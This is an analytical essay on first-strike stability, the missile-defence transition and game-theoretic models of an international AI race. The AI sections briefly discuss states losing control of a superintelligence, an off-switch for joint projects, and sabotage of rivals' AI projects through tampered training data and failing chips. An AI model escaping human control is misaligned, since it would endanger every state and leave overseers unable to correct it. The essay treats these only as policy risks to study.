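In his memoir for RAND, a research organisation, the retired general Glenn Kent explains why the usual test of deterrence bothered him. Analysts compared what the Soviet Union would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by staying at peace, and always found that war would be worse. But Soviet leaders in a crisis might not expect peace to continue, and would then have to compare striking first with waiting and perhaps suffering an American attack.

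Let C₁ be a country's loss if it strikes first and C₂ its loss if it strikes second. If its leaders think there is a chance q that the other side will attack, and assign no loss to continued peace, the expected loss from waiting is q × C₂. Striking first looks better once q exceeds C₁/C₂. When this ratio is low, a moderate suspicion is enough to start a war.

Kent and his colleague David Thaler built their index, set out in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, from these ratios. They multiplied the American ratio by the Soviet one:

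index = (C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

The index runs from 0, where at least one side could avoid all cost by going first, to 1, where going first brings no benefit to anybody. To find each cost, they took the share of its people, industry and other valued assets that a country would lose, and added 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that it failed to destroy:

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(enemy))

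The factor of 0.3 reflects their assumption that governments care more about limiting their own losses than about harming the enemy.

If two identical countries have vulnerable missiles, and the one that strikes first suffers 40% damage and inflicts 90%, the loss from striking first is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43. The loss from striking second is 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 1.08. The ratio of the first loss to the second is about 0.40 for each country, so the index is about 0.16. Leaders on either side would do better to attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 40%.

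If both countries move most of their missiles to submarines, a country that strikes first suffers 80% damage and inflicts 85%, at a cost of 0.845, while striking second has a cost of 0.91. The index rises to about 0.86. Leaders would have to be 93% sure of an attack before striking first made sense, and even then it would reduce their cost very little.

Kent used the index to compare sets of forces, and did not treat any score as safe or unsafe. The index measures *first-strike stability*, which depends only on the weapons and how countries deploy them. Crisis stability also depends on whether leaders are panicking, misinformed or wrong about the enemy's plans, and he thought nobody could quantify those factors.

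The strategists Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected the whole approach in 1988. They argued that it was wrong about why countries attack each other, since misunderstanding is seldom the main motive. Acton agrees that the main causes of war are political, but he answers that if relations have already broken down, it is still better for neither side to feel pressed to fire first.

Stability also has a drawback for a country that relies on nuclear threats. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling recommended threats as well as stability. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo suggesting that any first use of nuclear weapons should aim to show resolve and raise the risk for Moscow, rather than to destroy targets. Such a threat works because the conflict might escalate out of control. A safer nuclear balance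 therefore makes it harder to protect a distant ally this way. Kent saw the same conflict between stability and the American promise to defend Europe.

### Why fewer weapons may not help

Arms-control treaties have often limited the number of weapons. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that cutting the number alone does little for stability and may reduce it, because the types of weapon and how countries deploy them matter more.

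If a country has 2,000 warheads, half of them on submarines at sea that an attacker cannot find, at least 1,000 will survive any first strike. If a treaty then limits the country to 1,000 warheads, and it saves money by scrapping most of the submarines and keeping only 200 warheads at sea, its arsenal halves but the number sure to survive falls by 80%. Kent had this sort of case in mind when he warned that reducing the number of missile submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea could make a first strike more attractive. Banning mobile missiles on land could have the same effect.

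Even a cut that treats all weapons alike can have this effect. If a first strike destroys four-fifths of the enemy's missiles, a country with 1,000 keeps 200, while a country with 100 keeps only 20. A desperate government might risk retaliation by 20 missiles. Schelling had already noticed in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that worrying about surprise attack could reverse the usual answer about how many missiles a treaty should allow.

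Kent's group found that first-strike stability would improve if both sides cheated on a treaty by hiding extra missiles, provided each knew that the other had done so but not where the missiles were, because neither could target them. The group found this result so awkward that it decided not to emphasise it. It also advised both governments to regard putting submarines to sea and readying bombers early in a crisis as calming measures, because they leave fewer easy targets. Acton is more cautious, since an alert can look like preparation for war and dispersing weapons raises the risk of an accidental launch.

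None of this is an argument against having fewer nuclear weapons. A war fought with 100 warheads would kill far fewer people than one fought with 10,000, and the index only partly reflects that. The 1988 study recommended combining cuts with safer ways of basing the remaining weapons.

### A safe end state with a dangerous middle

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A 1972 treaty had limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defences, which left each open to retaliation by the other. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, was a research programme meant to find a way out of that vulnerability.

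The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for Congress, describes the plan, which was a long transition to an end state in which neither superpower could destroy the other's society. Researchers would first look for defences that were cheaper than the missiles needed to get past them. The government would decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them. The superpowers would then negotiate to deploy defences together while reducing their missiles until they reached that end state.

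Suppose, as a toy example, that two sides each have 1,000 warheads and equally good defences that protect only cities. One side strikes first, using 300 warheads to destroy 800 of the other's, which is possible because one warhead can destroy a missile carrying several. The victim fires its remaining 200 at the attacker's cities, and the attacker answers with its remaining 700.

| Warheads that each side's defences can stop | Landing on the side that strikes first | Landing on the side that waits |
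|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 700 |
| 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 200 | 0 | 500 |
| 500 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without defences, striking first gains little, because retaliation with 200 warheads is enough to ruin the attacker's country, and waiting would only make the ruin somewhat worse. With defences that stop 200 warheads, the attacker's cities are untouched while 500 warheads land on the side that waited, so leaders who thought war was coming would have a strong reason to start it. With defences that stop 1,000, nothing gets through and it no longer matters who strikes first.

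In the table, better defences never increase the damage a war would do to either side. At any stage, a supporter could truthfully say that the latest improvement would save cities if war came. But early improvements also make war more likely, which somebody who looked only at the damage would miss.

The example depends on what the defences protect. If they guarded missiles instead of cities, so that a first strike destroyed only 400 warheads, the victim would have 600 left to fire back and an attack would be less attractive. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise regarded defences for missile silos alone as fairly stabilising and defences for cities alone as destabilising.

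The most troublesome defences in its analysis were flexible ones that could protect either most of a country's land-based missiles or most of its cities from a limited attack, but not both. The result of a war would then depend on how each side divided its warheads and interceptors, which the other could only guess. Some analysts expected this uncertainty to discourage an attack. Others pointed out that it included a chance, absent without defences, that an attacker would escape retaliation almost completely.

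The Office most wanted to avoid that stage because it feared that the Soviet Union might use its missiles to weaken the American force and then defend itself very well against a "ragged" retaliation. Further cuts in missiles were supposed to be the way out, but the United States would find it very hard to agree to cut its own at that point, so a transition could get stuck in its most dangerous stage.

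The danger of this stage is also a state risk, and supporters expected the change to take decades. If the chance of a crisis serious enough to make leaders think about striking first is 5% a year, the chance of at least one such crisis over twenty years is about 64%.

### Whether there was a way around

RAND studied the transition twice, with conclusions that sound contradictory. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that the United States could reach Reagan's goal without either side having a great incentive to strike first at any point, provided the defences were highly survivable. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that defences deployed in competition with the other side's missiles generally erode stability.

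The 1986 study distinguished two ways of surviving a missile attack. A country has *assured survival* if its defences can stop every missile warhead the enemy owns. It has *conditional survival* if its defences can stop only the warheads the enemy has left after the country strikes first, so it survives only if it attacks first. A safe path has to reach assured survival without passing through conditional survival.

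RAND's example, as Kent retells it in his memoir, gave the United States 5,000 missile warheads, 3,000 of them on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union had 7,000, but only 1,000 were at sea. Each side's defences could stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union struck first, it would send 5,000 warheads at American missile silos, and 1,200 would get through. The United States would then have 800 land-based warheads and 3,000 at sea, a total of 3,800, which is exactly as many as the Soviet defences could stop.

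The United States had only 1,500 warheads suitable for destroying silos, and if it struck first, the Soviet defences would stop them all. The Soviet Union could then fire its 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 would get through. Equal defences would thus have given only the Soviet Union conditional survival. RAND calculated that the United States would have had to build defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate to avoid this.

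The safe path also required missiles that could survive an attack. In the toy example, suppose a first strike could destroy only 100 of the other side's 1,000 warheads. The attacker would then need defences able to stop the other 900. But defences that good would also protect the side that waited from the attacker's 700 remaining warheads, so there would be no level of defence at which a country could survive only by striking first.

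The earlier study examined whether a safe route existed, assuming both governments could take it by building survivable weapons and defences in the right proportions. By 1990, the later study was instead considering what would happen if each government built defences to blunt the other's missiles. In related calculations, Kent and Thaler started from the forces the two countries had around 1989, including bombers, which missile defences could not stop.

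They also used a different measure. The 1986 study looked for the point at which a country could escape missile attack altogether by striking first. The index also responds to partial gains from striking first, so it starts to fall while an attacker would still suffer serious damage. They calculated it for many combinations of American and Soviet defences. It was fairly high if neither side had any and high again if both had a great many. It was low in between, in what Kent called a "sinkhole", where the United States could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000.

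The two studies are therefore compatible. A safe route may have existed, but two rivals who each built what seemed useful would probably have missed it. The route was also politically awkward, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American lead in defences for years, and Soviet planners might well have seen that lead as preparation for a first strike.

Kent and Thaler did think there might be a level of defence high enough to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller nuclear power, but too low to upset the balance. In the toy example, defences that stopped 20 warheads would still leave the attacker facing 180. Such a level would have been an intermediate state worth having even if nobody went further. But the first phase of the defences the United States was planning seemed to exceed that level.

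Kent says in the RAND memoir that he once took the chart with the sinkhole to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, explained the method step by step and showed how defences could reduce stability. By his account, the official put his finger near the lowest point and said that this was where they wanted to be.

### Nitze's two tests

Some people inside the Reagan administration took the danger more seriously. In February 1985 the arms-control adviser Paul Nitze announced two conditions for deploying any new American defences. As TIME reported, the defences had to be survivable, because vulnerable ones would be "tempting targets for a first strike". They also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome them.

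The survivability test concerns crisis stability. If each side's defences depended on satellites that the other could shoot down, whichever side shot first might be protected while the other was exposed. The cost test concerns the arms race. If a warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $30 million, the other side can restore its threat for a third of what the defender spends, so it has a strong incentive to build more. If the costs are reversed, building more missiles wastes money.

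Nitze admitted that his standards were demanding. Many experts thought they were nearly impossible to meet, since almost any defence in space seemed vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons, and adding missiles had always been cheaper than adding defences.

Meeting both tests would not have removed the dangerous middle. Even if the defences in the toy example were invulnerable and cheap, when they could stop 200 warheads an attacker could still destroy 800 and suffer nothing in return. The tests cover whether the defences would survive and whether more missiles could overcome them at a reasonable price, but not whether each side's missiles could survive a first strike, which a safe path also required.

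Supporters of early deployment thought the transition was manageable. Anna (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed defending missile silos first, which would make a Soviet first strike less likely to succeed. American nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack while the wider defences were built. On the risk of an arms race, Anna argued that the Soviet Union would build more missiles only if it expected them to get through, and if that expectation was right, the United States would not build the defences.

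The logic of the toy example supports starting with silos. The argument about the arms race is weaker, because it assumes that both governments would know in advance which side would win. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the relative costs could remain unclear through many expensive rounds of measures and countermeasures. It also warned that Soviet planners might see silo defences as the start of a nationwide system and respond to that instead.

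### Negotiating before building

If the danger comes from building in competition, the obvious remedy is to agree on the sequence first. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling argued that a country can work with its enemies to make surprise attack less likely without giving up its own military policy, because the cooperation may improve its position. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned similarly about missile defence. It found a "compelling" set of reasons for a negotiated transition, and thought talks would probably have to start during research and development, since both sides planned their forces years ahead.

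An early agreement to cut arsenals could also have made complete protection quicker to reach. If both sides in the toy example cut to 200 warheads, defences that could stop 200 would protect them completely. Neither side would want to make that cut once it suspected that the other could already escape retaliation, so they would have needed to agree before either had useful defences.

Agreement would have been difficult even then. Soviet officials said publicly that they would answer American defences with more missiles. The Reagan administration wanted to negotiate but said it would not let Moscow veto a deployment. Some people thought the Soviet Union would agree to give up missiles only after seeing working defences, which would have meant starting negotiations later than the Office wanted.

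It was also unclear what a fair agreement would look like. The Office worked through a case in which the Soviet Union attacked American silos with 5,000 warheads. Without defences on either side, the United States could retaliate with about 4,500 warheads from submarines, and almost all would arrive. If each side could stop 1,250 warheads, the United States would save 250 silos and have about 5,200 warheads left, but only 3,950 would get past the Soviet defences. Identical defences would have weakened American retaliation, so negotiators would have had to trade different kinds of forces against one another and find ways to verify the result.

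Even trying to build nationwide defences carried a further risk, because the superpowers would have had to change or abandon the 1972 treaty to build them, or even to test most of the new technologies. The Office pointed out that the treaty might collapse before research had shown whether the defences would work. If they did not, the United States would have given up a tolerable arrangement for an unattainable one, and might still have needed more missiles to counter whatever the Soviet Union had built in the meantime.

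Neither country built the nationwide defences that Reagan had in mind, and the Cold War ended before either reached the middle stage. Nobody knows whether leaders in that stage would have felt the temptation to strike first that RAND calculated, or whether fear and habit would have held them back. The end state is untested too, and the Office worried that an enemy with smuggled bombs or a secret way through could blackmail even a country with very good defences. But however this would have turned out, the arithmetic shows that a much more dangerous arrangement can lie between two fairly safe ones.

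## Shifting power, preventive attack and the AI race

In the missile-defence case, each superpower might have fired first because it feared that the other was about to. A country can also attack a rival that has no plans to attack it, because it expects to be weaker and get worse terms later. AI could give a government that motive if the government thought a rival's lead was about to become permanent.

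### Why a weakening state might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no authority above states can enforce the promise.

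Suppose two states must divide the income from a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would keep whatever income remained. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the rising state. A deal that gave the declining state 55 and the rising state 45 would be better for both than war.

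From the second year, however, the declining state's chance of winning will be only 20%. The rising state could then fight for the remaining 90 and expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62, so it will leave its rival no more than 28. Even if the rising state hands over all of the first year's income, the declining state gets at most 10 + 28 = 38 by keeping the peace. Fighting now is worth 50, so the declining state attacks. The rising state would gladly sign the deal for 55, but both sides know it would gain by breaking the deal a year later.

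The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 60% to 20% in four equal yearly steps, the rising state could compensate the declining state for each small loss as it happened. The declining state could then get as much as 61 from peace and would have no reason to fight.

Fearon's article also considers governments that have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. If each state in the example thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 60 from a war, and no division of 100 could give both that much. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such mistakes more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, and a secret cyberattack could leave a country weaker than its leaders know.

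### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Such an attack would have been preventive, since China did not yet have a bomb.

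The motives for pre-emptive and preventive attack need different remedies. Missiles that can survive a first strike make pre-emption less attractive, but they do less to discourage a preventive attack if a government fears that a rival's future AI will find those missiles.

A preventive motive in one country can also create a pre-emptive motive in another. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a country close to superintelligence that expects its rival to attack before it gets there, and so has a reason to strike first. The rival's preventive motive and the leader's pre-emptive one each give the other country more reason to be afraid.

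It is uncertain whether AI would lead a government to launch a preventive attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two reasons a state might go to war: to secure the advantages of AGI for itself and to deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to picture the United States or China starting a war with another nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as training software.

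They also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. An AI race could make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous too, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

The fear of a permanent shift depends on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon says he expects countermeasures to prevent that. He and other sceptics also point out that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Other writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. If these sceptics are right, the declining state's chances would never fall as far as they do in the example.

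But the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. They are also reluctant to rely on forecasts of what a superintelligence could do, and compare such forecasting to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

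### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to wreck its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state races to superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Other states have reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to begin.

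They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

A rival would have several ways to interfere, and could begin with the mildest:

- spying on the developer's staff and facilities
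- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- missile strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Protecting a project from all this would be difficult. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It could still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

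In the earlier example, sabotage costs the declining state less than war. If the state can keep its chance of winning at 60% by damaging the project that would lower that chance, it no longer has to fight in the first year. The two states can go on dividing the income roughly as they do now.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres to stay vulnerable, much as the 1972 missile-defence treaty kept cities vulnerable. They suggest that states agree to build the centres far from cities, leave them unhardened and say in advance which steps would provoke which response. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from one that only runs a chatbot.

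### Would the threat work?

Observing a rival's progress is harder than counting its data centres. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. Spies might also miss a breakthrough in one of many scattered laboratories, or learn of it too late to report it in time. Spying could itself cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its research.

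Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts recognise 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the innocent ones. They will flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so about five alarms in six will be false. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms, but analysts would also miss more real bids.

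Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy, and that inspections and agreed responses would reduce the danger. This is a fair defence of the inspections but a weaker one of the threats, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will find it harder to do nothing when it receives a doubtful report.

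In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that there is no clear point at which a rival should act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. If machines do 60% of a laboratory's research this year, then 75% and then 90%, no single step looks worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that full automation is a usable red line, and that a threat can work even if the red line is inexact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The exact threshold is unclear, but nobody has brought down the American power grid.

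But Wildeford and Delaney use much the same policy as evidence against the strategy. If Washington might respond to a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would take an enormous risk by sabotaging an American AI project. The vague threat that protects the power grid could also cover data centres. A red line deters only if the country that drew it is more willing to act than its rival is to retaliate.

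The red line might also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis of MIRI, who suggests that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections are wrong. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but would also cover more ordinary research and be harder to justify enforcing.

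Sabotage may fail too, because developers can rebuild data centres, move the work or spread it over many sites. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also argue that a country may as well pursue its project, since it loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it.

Suppose a project costs $200 billion and a government values the resulting dominance at $2 trillion. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, the project's expected benefit is still $400 billion, twice its cost. Sabotage alone would deter the government only if its chance of success were above 90%. The rival could also threaten further punishment, but that punishment would bring the two sides closer to war.

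Hendrycks and Khoja say the strategy would be useful even against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend money and time protecting its project. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and others would learn about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence.

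Their example of current practice is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This shows that powerful states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project. But Iran does not have nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do, so the example is little evidence of how a nuclear power would react to being the target.

### An end state or a way of buying time?

The standoff's proponents treat it as an intermediate state. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it is "not meant to persist for decades". They hope states will grow richer and less hostile during it, and then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to hold for "some years", until inspections can support something more stable.

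The standoff would be a poor permanent arrangement. The threat works best while advanced AI needs a few enormous buildings. Better algorithms could change that, as they could undermine a treaty. The standoff is also a source of state risk. If it brought a 3% chance of war each year, the cumulative chance would be about 14% over five years and 60% over thirty.

The commitment problem comes back when the standoff ends. A country that hosts the joint project could seize the results just as they became decisive, whatever it had promised. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, which would let the others stop the project without trusting the host. The switch would have to keep working as the AI grew more capable, and states would need to agree on it before anyone was close to winning.

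Wildeford and Delaney are more concerned about where the strategy leads. They say that by accepting it, the United States would help lock in the present balance of power and might give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They suggest that the United States could instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. They admit that this would be risky, but are not sure it would be riskier than a standoff without clear rules. Someone who cares only about getting through the transition would count the preserved balance as a benefit, provided it prevented a war.

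Other proposals would instead make sabotage harder. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict over AI partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

The choice between vulnerable and resilient data centres depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring. If the advantage would be modest, resilience is better, because it removes the temptation of an easy attack and nobody needs the ability to stop a rival's project. If the advantage would be overwhelming, the weaker side would fear a protected project and might attack before the protection was complete. Restraint by the stronger side could reassure it, but only if it believed that restraint would continue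 after the stronger side had won.

### When a worse catastrophe does not slow the race

One might expect governments to become more careful as the possible damage from AI grows. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (draft of May 2026), argues that in a race they would not. In the model, two states can each be the first to deploy a superintelligent AI. Four quantities describe the decision:

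- *V* is the value of an AI that works safely.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the damage that each state suffers if it is not.

If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that comes second gets nothing from a safe AI but suffers the full damage from an unsafe one, so its position is worth −(1 − π)D. The term for damage is the same in both expressions and cancels when a government compares them. Going first is better whenever

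V > I/π.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, V is the value of disarming the enemy, I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. A state that waits remains at peace, which counts as zero. Attacking is then worthwhile only if V is above

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the nuclear threshold is 37.5 and the AI race threshold is 12.5. If D rises to 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to 262.5, while the AI race threshold stays at 12.5.

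In the AI race with D = 100, suppose the prize is worth 20. Deploying first then has an expected value of 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and coming second has an expected value of −20. Both governments would rather deploy than come second, although both would be better off if nobody deployed, which has a value of zero. Tan calls the range of prizes that leads to this outcome the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the damage increases.

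The result depends on what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case it survives, but Tan assumes that in the AI race its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of safety, π. Any damage falls equally on both states, and the loser of the race gets almost none of the benefit. Safety research makes AI safer over time in the model, but Tan holds π fixed when comparing first place with second, so waiting does not make AI any safer in that comparison.

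Dropping the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy shows how much it matters. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and let the outcome be worth zero if neither does. The threshold becomes

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

If q is 1, this is Tan's race, and if q is 0, it has the same form as the nuclear threshold. With the same figures as before and an even chance that the rival holds back, the threshold is 25, and it rises with the damage. The danger of catastrophe therefore restrains a government that thinks its rival might hold back in return.

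This also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race. The claim would hold in Tan's model if a disaster only made governments revise their estimate of D. But a disaster might also convince each government that the other had become more cautious, which would lower q.

Distrust of a rival's safety standards has the opposite effect. If a government thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the threshold with D = 100 falls from 12.5 to zero. The government would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. When there is this kind of distrust, making the catastrophe worse speeds up the race.

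Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to require developers to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage D to make a state wait as long as would be best for both. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would help. The second remedy is for the winner to share its gains. In the example, promising the loser 40% would be enough.

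That promise faces the commitment problem. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to pay, and the loser could not force it to. A deposit placed with a third party before any state gains that advantage is more credible, because the state gives up the money while others can still insist on it.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins, or to pause and make its AI completely safe. Pausing slows a state down, so a rival that keeps racing is more likely to win.

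Four variables determine what the states do. They are the leader's head start, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *C*, the cost of losing control. A safe win counts as 1, so C = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Depending on these values, the states are in one of four "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, both race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.
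- In *Trust*, each prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause out of self-interest.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas put the boundaries at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. Below the lower figure, both race. Above the higher one, each does best to pause whatever the other does. In between, either outcome is stable, as it is for C = 5:

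| This state's choice | Its expected value if the rival pauses | Its expected value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A government in this position should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20% likely to pause. At C = 2, it would need to be about 79% sure. Greater fear of catastrophe thus lets a government pause with much less trust in its rival, but that fear would have to be far greater still before the government needed no trust at all.

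Smaller prizes also help. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More technical uncertainty also favours pausing, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

A large lead creates a different problem, because a leader that uses its lead to work on safety may give a reckless competitor its best chance to win. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, the state behind has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it races while the leader pauses. So for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though its rival does not.

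The results differ from Tan's because pausing reduces the danger here. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and would then build a safe AI. This lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to just about 12%, so pausing alone is justified only if C is very high. If the rival pauses, the state can remove the risk entirely by pausing too.

That last step may make pausing look better than it is. The "moratorium" in the model still ends with somebody building superintelligence that is certain to be safe, whereas a real pause could end with the alignment problem unsolved. The model also has only two states, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and it assumes that each can pause without having to prove that it has done so.

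Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing opinion polls, researchers' warnings and the safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. These are signs of concern, but founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than halting its most advanced AI projects. President Trump's refusal this year to cooperate with China on AI safety suggests that wider public concern has not yet produced much trust.

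### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue, without a formal model, against racing. A country that races may lose, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. They expect a race to encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder. A cautious developer could then lose to one that ignored the danger.

The losing side might also take greater risks with its nuclear weapons. A state that feared a sudden attack could let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Several governments have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, especially one that was falling behind.

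How much risk a government accepts may depend on what it thinks will happen if it loses. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

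Much of the case against racing depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. If China were already racing, American restraint would do less to prevent a race, although the danger of losing control of the AI would remain.

They would start with cooperation on safety research, partly because neither side has to trust the other with power. Neither government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

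Tan's example shows how this could help even if both countries kept racing. The government that expected its rival's AI to be safe only 70% of the time was willing to deploy its own for no benefit. If it shared its methods and both AIs became 80% safe, that reason for haste would disappear, and the threshold would return to 12.5.

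## What studies of political transitions show

No two countries have ever gone through the missile-defence transition, so nobody knows how dangerous its middle stage would have been. Political transitions are much more common. Since 1816, many countries have moved from autocracy towards democracy or back, and many have stopped partway, so political scientists can count how often war followed.

Two claims about this record are easy to confuse, but they support different advice. The first, which corresponds to state risk, is that regimes partway between autocracy and democracy are dangerous to live in, however long they have existed. The second, which corresponds to step risk, is that changing regime is dangerous, wherever the change leads.

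Suppose a country becomes half democratic and stays that way for ten years. If being half democratic is itself dangerous, the country might face a 3% chance of civil war every year, or 26% over the decade. If the danger comes from the change, the chance might be 10% in each of the first two years and 1% in each of the other eight, or 25% over the decade. The totals are nearly equal, but the first case gives leaders a reason to move quickly to full democracy. In the second, they may do better to stay half democratic, because most of the danger has passed after two years and another big change could bring it back.

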